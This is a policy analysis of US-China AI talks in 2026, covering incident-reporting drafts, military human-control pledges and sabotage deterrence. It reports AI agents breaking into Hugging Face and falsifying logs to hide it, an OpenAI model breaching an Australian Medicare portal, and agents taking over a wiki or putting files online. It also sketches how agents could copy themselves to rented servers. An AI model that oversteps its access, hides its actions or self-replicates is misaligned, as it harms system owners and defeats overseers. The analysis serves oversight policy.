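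These thresholds could give different results for incidents that have already happened. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. This was unauthorised access, so it would meet Triolo's threshold. It would meet Chan's only if officials judged the harm serious, and it might take them days to find out how serious it was. A low threshold would give the other country an early warning but oblige each government to report many embarrassing accidents at its own companies.

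Triolo points out that both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents to them, and technical staff to run the channel. He thinks the channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. China has resisted notifying the United States of missile launches because it worries about revealing such information. An accurate report on an AI accident would reveal more than the time and place of a missile test, since it might have to explain what the model was doing and how it got out.

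Chinese negotiators wanted to make the arrangement more precise. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题* summarises a 2 October post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, which cites the negotiators' plans for the November talks. The two sides would first agree on how to classify and grade risks, including what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents each must report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report. Yuyuan Tantian argued that the mechanism could not remain a verbal promise, and called for other countries to have a say in AI governance.

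Grading incidents would have an advantage over a single red line. If governments only have to report catastrophes, officials will argue over whether a borderline case is one, and may send no message while they argue. With several grades, a minor break-in could lead to a message between technical staff and a major one to a call between leaders. If the two sides later found that they had graded some kind of incident too low, they could raise its grade without reopening the whole agreement. But every added grade creates another boundary to dispute, and a government that feared the response attached to a high grade would have reason to choose a lower one.

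The grades would also burden the two countries unequally. The escaped agents in VOA's account came from an American company, so a scale that put loss of control at the top would, for now, expose American laboratories more. World Journal reports that openly released models have been important to China's effort to catch up, so a scale that treated their release as a grave danger would burden China more. The newsletter aisafetychina reports that a Chinese expert has already objected to risk assessments "defined unilaterally by the US" and warned against using AI security as an all-purpose justification for restrictions.

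It is harder to judge how well each government had prepared. Tsinghua University's centre for international security (CISS) complained that one side had yet to set out a clear public agenda, which left many of the proposed topics for the United States to shape. The post of 2 October filled part of that gap, but it was a list of topics cited by a state media account, not a published negotiating position.

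### The speech, the chip rule and Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a New York speech reported by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The dialogue was also meant to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He also said nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences.

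These aims are much more modest than limits on what either country can build. Exchanging test methods could still be valuable, because the two countries can hardly agree on how serious a risk is if they measure it differently. But a government can share its methods and keep its results secret.

Six days later the United States restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent's Treasury was therefore leading both the AI dialogue and a measure that Beijing saw as hostile to Chinese AI. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

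Neither government treated the rule as a violation of the SI Dialogue, and the dialogue's published terms did not forbid it. Whether the rule conflicted with the broader phrase depends on which government's explanation one uses. Chinese officials could argue that cutting off computing power went beyond the proper limits of competition. The White House had promised only respect, fairness and reciprocity, and could argue that withholding its best technology from a rival was consistent with all three.

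Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). According to the Chinese account, they promised to draw up an action plan for their "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and to cooperate more on AI. The United States had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times reported this in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The plan's contents and deadline were still unknown. It could become the first document to specify what the phrase requires, or it could be another list of topics to discuss.

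Xi asked for more coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He also urged the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump replied the United States did not support Taiwan independence. Wu Xinbo, an international relations scholar at Fudan University, told the same newspaper that the handling of Taiwan "bears directly on strategic stability".

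Later that day Trump, Xi and Putin endorsed "strategic stability" in their declaration on nuclear risks, again without defining it. Within a few hours, Xi had used the term in a text about relations with Washington and in another about nuclear powers. Neither text specifies whether the two uses mean the same thing.

United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next round of AI talks was planned for 27 November. The news reports on the Shenzhen summit were published before then, so they can't show whether the session took place, and no result has been confirmed. If the negotiators agreed on grades of risk or reporting deadlines, the channel would have become much more specific than anything the two presidents had announced.

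### Humans in military decisions

The most specific AI commitment of November came from a CNBC interview on the 20th, in which Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying, "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

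VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account includes the general aim of keeping AI under human control but mentions no limits on military systems. Xi may have agreed to the military principle during the talks and left it out of his government's text, or Bessent may have given a military meaning to a broader remark about human control. The two accounts are compatible, but at the time only the American one described a Chinese commitment about its armed forces.

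Even as Bessent described it, the agreement would be hard to apply. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Suppose an officer authorises a two-day operation, and software selects 300 targets and orders attacks on them. If approving the operation is enough, one human decision covers all 300 attacks. If each strike needs approval, the officer has to make 300 decisions, perhaps with a few seconds for each, and may accept whatever the software recommends. The word "major" leaves another gap, because a small attack at sea can start a large war. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored.

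This promise goes further than the one made in Lima because it covers much more than nuclear weapons. It may also be more vulnerable to a change in the balance of power. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has sought AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. A side that relied on speed to offset other weaknesses would give up more by waiting for human approval. The decision to use nuclear weapons is different, because both governments already want to keep control of it themselves.

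The written and spoken record differs on nearly every point:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the relationship, May | "Fairness and reciprocity" | Bounded competition, managed differences, core interests, the joint communiqués |
| Taiwan, May | Absent from the fact sheet | The most important issue |
| Talks on AI, September | A Super Intelligence Dialogue | An AI dialogue |
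| Incident channel, September | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |
| Action plan, November | No account published when the Chinese one appeared | Both sides will develop one |
| AI and military force, November | Human involvement in major operations, in an interview | AI under human control, with no mention of armed forces |

### Whether the vagueness is useful

Zongyuan Zoe Liu calls the outcome of the May summit "a mutually useful ambiguity". In her account, Trump wanted visible deals before the midterm elections, while Xi wanted time and recognition. Trying to define the summit's phrase would have forced them to argue about Taiwan and export controls, and might have kept both men from getting what they came for. Instead they created a regular forum for bargaining and a vocabulary for it. But she also warns that the relationship may be calm enough to reduce immediate danger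 while leaving each side free to keep contesting the rules, and that allies may find that the two governments have bargained over matters that affect them.

In *Building a Relationship Based on Strategic Stability*, the Chinese scholars Sun and Zhang (2026) are more hopeful. They expect the idea to solidify if the two governments improve their crisis communication and keep producing practical results. On this view, a phrase can start out loose and gain meaning through use. The boards created in May offer some support for this. They began work in September, and the trade board held its first full meeting by video on 13 November. But the boards have a defined task, such as reducing tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, which officials can do without deciding what strategic stability is.

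Others see the phrase as a success for Beijing. The Arms Control Association describes it as a new Chinese attempt to frame the relationship, and says the White House then echoed it. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) likewise lists American endorsement of it among the summit's results. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) argues that Xi's framework seems intended to win China time and strategic space by heading off new tariffs and export controls, and to encourage American pressure on Taiwan.

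If China wanted to use the phrase to prevent export controls, it had failed by 16 November. The United States adopted Beijing's vocabulary in May, added a word to it in September and tightened access to chips anyway. Trump's remark about Taiwan independence is also weak evidence of a concession, because earlier presidents had taken the same position. Beijing did gain a term it can cite in later disputes. When Washington next sells arms to Taiwan or restricts a technology, Chinese officials can say that the United States is violating a relationship its own president endorsed. Such a complaint has no legal force, but it could influence other governments and make officials in Washington hesitate.

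The ambiguity seems more useful for the general relationship than for AI. Two governments can trade and hold summits for years without agreeing on what stability means. But an official who learns that an AI agent has escaped from a laboratory has to decide within hours whether to call the other side, and the phrase "risks and benefits" is too vague to guide that decision. The Chinese plan for graded incidents takes this problem into account. The two governments could keep the wording about their relationship vague and still write exact rules for the channel.

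Beijing's broad use of the phrase makes that separation harder to maintain. The Chinese foreign ministry describes the AI dialogue as part of building the constructive relationship, and Wang's explanation makes that relationship depend on core interests. If China suspended contacts over Taiwan, it could therefore present the loss of the AI talks as a natural consequence. The talks are also tied to tariffs because they are part of the trade negotiations. This gives them two powerful sponsors, which the Geneva channel lacked, but a trade war could end them.

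### The balance of power behind the talks

After the September summit, Trump described his incentives: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He put the American lead at a year or a year and a half, and said some people thought it was two years. In May, Bessent had presented the American lead as good news for the coming talks. Neither ruled out cooperation on accidents, but both treated the lead as the reason the United States could enter the dialogue.

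Trump is an interested party, and he did not say what his figure measured. A lead in the best available model can differ from a lead in chips, in the number of models a country can run, or in military use. Bessent said China's effort to build its own chips was "probably many years behind". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States had the advantage but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up. These statements can all be true, because a country with weaker chips can partly compensate with better training methods, imported hardware or rented computing power.

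Based on the estimates of training efficiency, a short lead in time might coexist with a large lead in hardware. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a laboratory 18 months behind can match the leader's 18-month-old model with about a fifth of the compute the leader used to train it. If it falls tenfold, the laboratory needs about a thirtieth. This assumes the laboratory has learned the more efficient methods, and it does not help the laboratory match the leader's newest model. The leader could also use its extra chips to run many more copies of any model both sides had.

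Chinese commentators, by contrast, claimed that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing its lead, according to Asia Times (2026). As evidence, they cited partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July. They also expected tighter American controls to push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Bessent acknowledged that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it could buy with a licence, while it tried to build its own.

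Each side has reason to expect that its position will improve, or at least says so. Trump intends to keep the American lead, and Chinese commentators expect the controls to speed up China's progress. In Fearon's account, a side that expects to be stronger later does not want to fix terms now, and both sides may feel that way. Vague wording lets them postpone the bargain, but they can't both be right about how the balance will shift. Once that becomes clearer, the side that has gained will have little reason to accept the precise terms the other then wants, and it can use the old wording to justify refusing.

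Early warning of AI accidents is less exposed to this problem, because an agent that escapes in either country can do damage in the other, regardless of which has the better models. Still, Trump wanted to share less because the United States was ahead, and China may hesitate to reveal how far behind it is. The trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027. Because the same two officials ran the trade talks and the AI dialogue, a dispute over tariffs or rare earths could test the dialogue before any AI accident did.

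## One AI commitment written four ways and tested against three capability shifts

If the United States and China write exact rules for their AI-incident channel, they can choose from the same devices as earlier negotiators. To illustrate how each device would work, suppose each side promises to tell the other when its AI agents gain unauthorised access to computer systems in the other's territory. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself, for instance by searching websites and running code.) Neither government has proposed this commitment in these words, but its trigger is the one Triolo suggested to VOA.

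### Four drafts

| Draft | Text |
|---|---|
| Exact | If an AI agent operated from one party's territory gains unauthorised access to a computer system in the other's, the first party will notify the other within 24 hours. |
| Reviewed | The exact text, plus: The parties will meet every six months to revise the trigger and the deadline. Any change needs the consent of both. |
| Linked | The exact text, plus: The leading party will keep licensing an agreed class of AI chips for export to the other. Either party may stop performing its side if the other does. |
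| General | Each party will give the other timely notice of serious incidents involving its AI agents. |

If an intelligence service used an AI agent to break into a foreign ministry, the exact draft would require its government to admit it within a day, and no government would. A realistic version would cover only access that the operator did not intend. But then a government that finds a foreign AI agent in its network, and has received no notice, can't tell whether the other side is spying or doesn't know its agent is there.

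### The Medicare portal

An incident shows how much the exact draft leaves open. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that one task was to find the government's spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the model could not find the figures by ordinary means, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. There it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened anyone's medical records.

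Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timing from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent entered the portal between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian time. It was still 18 June in San Francisco, which probably explains why other accounts give that date. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September.

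Suppose the exact draft had bound the United States and Australia. It sets a 24-hour deadline without specifying when the 24 hours begin.

| The 24 hours run from | Notice due | Position when OpenAI sent its email |
|---|---|---|
| The break-in | 20 June | About 82 days late |
| The company's discovery | 13 August at the latest | At least 28 days late |
| The US government's knowledge | Depends on when Washington learned | Possibly not late at all |

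Nobody at OpenAI knew about the break-in on 20 June, so the company could have met the earliest deadline only by watching its agents in real time. Requiring that kind of monitoring may be a good reason to choose the earliest deadline. A deadline that runs from discovery gives companies a reason not to review their old runs, because the deadline never starts if they discover nothing. OpenAI did review its old runs, and doing so exposed it to blame.

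The last option is the most comfortable for governments because Washington, for example, could not be late until somebody told it about an incident. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that in September OpenAI was still working on proposals for reporting such incidents to the US government. Without domestic reporting rules, a government could keep the promise simply because nobody had told it about any incidents.

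"Discovery" is also an ambiguous starting point. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts. A company could argue in good faith that it had not discovered unauthorised access until it had established that the access was unauthorised. Kwon now thinks it is better to send partial information early. An early notice would also need a follow-up, because the first findings may change. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI's security team wrote that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the later statement reported by IT-Online lists credentials among the items retrieved.

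The recipient was also slow. The email went to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws, and nobody at Services Australia saw it for almost 36 hours. Staff did not confirm the flaw until 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September. If a notice counts only once someone has read it, a sender could miss a 24-hour deadline because the recipient was slow to open it. Washington and Moscow avoid this by running their risk reduction centres around the clock.

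OpenAI's review also found that its models had gone looking for data on other Australian sites, and these cases test the trigger:

- At the Victorian health department, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve settings and survey statistics. OpenAI considers it unclear whether this information should have been accessible.
- At the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales, a model used a public mapping tool that supplies its own credentials to every visitor, but the system returned internal job logs as well as public data.
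- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried to get past access controls and failed.

The exact draft clearly covers Medicare and excludes the failed attempts, although a failed break-in may be a useful warning. Lawyers could argue at length about whether it covers the other two.

The general draft would have avoided those arguments but started another over which incidents are serious. Services Australia first rated the Medicare incident's impact "low". About a week later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and said Australia had expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). If one government can reach both judgments about the same break-in, two rival governments would find it hard to agree.

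Companies can report faster than the 12 weeks OpenAI took in the summer. OpenAI later began monitoring training runs as they happened, and Kwon said this had let it warn the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is still twice the limit in the exact draft. OpenAI's voluntary framework for publishing incidents aims for six business days in simple cases and 12 in those that need a minor investigation, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no fixed timetable, so the most worrying incidents may be published last.

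### Three shifts in capability

The rest of the test assumes that the 24 hours start at the operator's discovery, that each government requires its companies to report to it, and that either side may withdraw by giving notice. The table shows what a side that regrets the bargain could do without withdrawing.

| | The weaker side catches up | The leader pulls far ahead | The danger moves outside the trigger |
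|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Search old logs less, so that fewer discoveries start the clock | Send notices that meet the rule and reveal almost nothing | Stay silent lawfully |
| Reviewed | Ask for a narrower trigger, but keep the old one if refused | Ask for a longer deadline, from a stronger position | Block a new trigger |
| Linked | Give up the chips and stop reporting | Threaten to withhold chips the other side badly needs | Stay silent and still receive the chips |
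| General | Call fewer incidents serious | Call fewer incidents serious | Decide that the new danger does not count |

#### The weaker side catches up

At first the leader would send most of the notices, because its laboratories run more of the capable agents. Suppose its agents cause 20 reportable break-ins a year and the weaker side's agents cause two. The weaker side then receives ten notices for every one it sends. If it catches up and its agents also cause 20, it receives only one for every one it sends. The agreement is now worse for the rising side, and its rival may also learn from each notice how capable its agents have become, so the rising side is more likely than the leader to want to leave.

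It has only a weak incentive to leave, though, because it still learns about 20 intrusions into its own systems. Under the exact draft, it is more likely to let its laboratories search less hard than to withdraw. Six-monthly review lets it object, but the old text stays in force if the leader refuses a change, as the CFE limits did.

The linked draft weakens most. Suppose reporting harms the rising side by 10 units a year, through embarrassment and lost secrets, while the chip licences benefit it by 30. It then has good reason to report. Once it makes good chips of its own, the licences may be worth only 5, and even the certainty of losing them is no longer reason enough to report. A side that would have kept reporting in order to receive notices can now lawfully stop by declining the chips and letting the whole arrangement lapse.

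The leader would notice under-reporting only if its own companies and agencies caught the intruders. The Australian case is discouraging, since Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Journalists and employees sometimes reveal what a company hasn't reported. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a German wiki only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees. A Chinese laboratory would probably face less of this scrutiny.

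#### The leader pulls far ahead

Now suppose the leader automates AI research, so that AI systems do most of the work of designing their successors. The leader may then run many more agents and have many more incidents. Honest notices of those incidents could reveal the research that put it ahead. The leader therefore wants to leave the commitment, while the other side wants the notices more than before.

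The weaker side is also least able to tell whether it is getting them. Australia missed the Medicare breach, which Kwon described as "not super-sophisticated", and agents several generations better would leave fewer traces. The leader could use its own models to find the weaker side's agents without any help, so only the weaker side depends on the promise, although it still formally binds both.

A review every six months may be too slow here. If the number of agents doubled every three months, it would quadruple between meetings. The leader would also arrive with less to fear from failure. Changes need both sides' consent, so the leader can't lengthen the deadline alone. This gives the weaker side some protection, but the text doesn't ensure that the notices are informative.

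Under the linked draft, the pressure reverses. The weaker side needs the leader's chips more than ever and will report punctually to keep them. If the leader sends empty notices, the weaker side can only stop sending its own. The leader can do without those, so the clause would barely constrain it.

The leader would still have one selfish reason to send some notices. If its agent damages a power station in a rival nuclear state, the leader wants that state to know quickly that nobody ordered an attack. This reason gets stronger as agents become more powerful, and it applies under any of the drafts. But it covers only incidents the rival is likely to notice. If nobody has detected an intrusion, the leader gains most by saying nothing.

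#### The danger moves outside the trigger

The exact draft assumes that a dangerous agent breaks into something, but some incidents OpenAI has disclosed involved no break-in. In October 2025, according to The Indian Express, a model that could not find the information it needed for a test uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service and tried to cite it as a source. In April 2026, a group of agents was supposed to complete a workbook using only local files, but one put the files on the public internet and sent the others a link.

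These episodes did little harm, but more capable agents could do more harm with the same methods. An agent might rent a server with a valid account, copy itself there and coordinate with other copies through public websites. It would have authorised access to every system it used. The server might also be in a third country, outside the territory the draft covers.

In this case, both sides can obey the agreement while the danger grows, so neither needs to leave it. The side whose agents behave this way will want to keep the old text, while the side they harm will want a new one. The harmed side might notice the damage, but it could not point to a violation. Under the linked draft, chip shipments would continue in return for notices that no longer covered the main threat.

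Six-monthly review has its best chance of working here, provided that both countries run such agents and fear them, because neither then gains much by blocking a new trigger. If only one side has them, the talks could drag on, as the American and Russian talks over missile speeds did. The general draft covers the new danger from the first day, since a self-copying agent is plainly an incident involving AI. But a country sends a notice only if it judges the incident serious, and after the Medicare case, relying on that judgment would be unwise.

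### What outsiders can check

Most research on verifying AI agreements addresses a different question, whether a country is using large numbers of chips in ways it promised not to. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) considers rules on AI development and deployment involving thousands of high-end chips. It describes six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features built into the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower protection. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify compliance this way, with considerable redundancy, but many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) also treats verifiability as dependent on the agreement, so a government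 can make checking easier by choosing what to promise.

Large data centres are comparatively easy to find because they need land, power and cooling. It's much harder to learn from outside what their chips are computing, or whether a few engineers have found a more efficient way to train a model.

An intrusion by a single agent is even harder to detect. Monitors on OpenAI's chips might have detected training in June, but not that one run among billions had entered an Australian portal. Only the agents' own logs would show that, and searching them is a huge job even for OpenAI, which said it was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 GPUs to review around 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age. A foreign inspector would need access to the same logs, which also record how the company trains and tests its models.

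A less intrusive method may be for each company to publish a short cryptographic fingerprint of its logs every day. If a dispute arose about 19 June, the company would show that day's logs to an agreed investigator, who could check that they produced the same fingerprint. A match would prove that nobody had altered the logs after the company published the fingerprint, but not that the company had logged everything.

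The people-based methods suit this commitment better than the devices do, because employees may know about an incident that no sensor records. Domestic law could also help. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that Australia announced on 10 November that AI companies would have to report immediately when their models misbehaved. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), however, reports that under the accepted recommendations officials will only consider reporting rules with time limits, and that there is not yet a duty or a start date. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Washington and Beijing would have to create such duties separately and then trust each other to enforce them.

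### A commitment that depends on the balance

The incident promise benefits both sides even when one is ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a very different kind of commitment. They argue that rival powers can deter each other from racing for AI dominance because each expects the others to sabotage any aggressive bid, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres if necessary. They call this condition "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the position of the major powers. To make it safer, they propose that governments clarify the steps of escalation and keep data centres away from cities.

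Suppose two governments promised not to make such a bid. An exact draft would need a red line. If the line were a limit on training compute, better algorithms would soon let a state build the forbidden system without exceeding it. If it were a limit on the share of AI research done by AI, the rival could not see when a state had crossed it. A general promise to avoid "destabilising" projects would leave each side guessing what the other would attack. Regular review through inspections or data exchanges could help a little. The promise already relies on linkage, since each side's restraint depends on the other's.

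The threat of sabotage deters the leader only if *q* × *L* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *G*, where *q* is the chance that sabotage succeeds, *G* is what the leader gains by finishing the project and *L* is what it loses if its rival wrecks it. If *G* is 100 and *L* is 30, *q* has to be above about 77 percent. If the leader expects failing to finish the project to bring on a war, and *L* is therefore 1,000, *q* needs to be only about 9 percent. So when the prize is very large, either sabotage has to be extremely reliable or the fear of war has to provide most of the deterrence.

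This makes the arrangement sensitive to every shift in the earlier test. If the weaker side catches up, both sides have projects to lose and probably the means to attack. The proposal fits this case best. If the leader pulls ahead, its better AI may protect its data centres and lower *q*. The weaker side can foresee this and may attack while it still can, as Fearon's declining state does. If researchers learn to train powerful models on scattered or modest hardware, losing a data centre may no longer stop the project. In the last two cases, the leader wants to leave the arrangement and can do so by improving its defences, which its rival may not recognise as a breach.

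Critics have raised several of these difficulties. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (RAND, 2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr question both the comparison with nuclear deterrence and the assumption that attacks could reliably stop a rival's programme. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that states see too little of each other's progress to know when to act. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, who also worked on the MIRI draft treaty, accepts deterrence as a goal but wants clearer red lines that come earlier in development.

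Deterrence can work without certainty. Nuclear powers have left some red lines vague, and a cautious government might hold back from a project if it thought there was even a modest chance of war. But a vague red line does less to reassure a declining rival, which has to decide whether waiting another year will leave it unable to act.

The sabotage threat would also make the incident promise harder to keep. If an American research agent looking for statistics broke into a Chinese AI laboratory's network, Chinese officials who expected sabotage might see the intrusion as the start of an attack. A notice within 24 hours could calm them if they believed it, but they might not, because a real saboteur would have strong reason to send the same notice.
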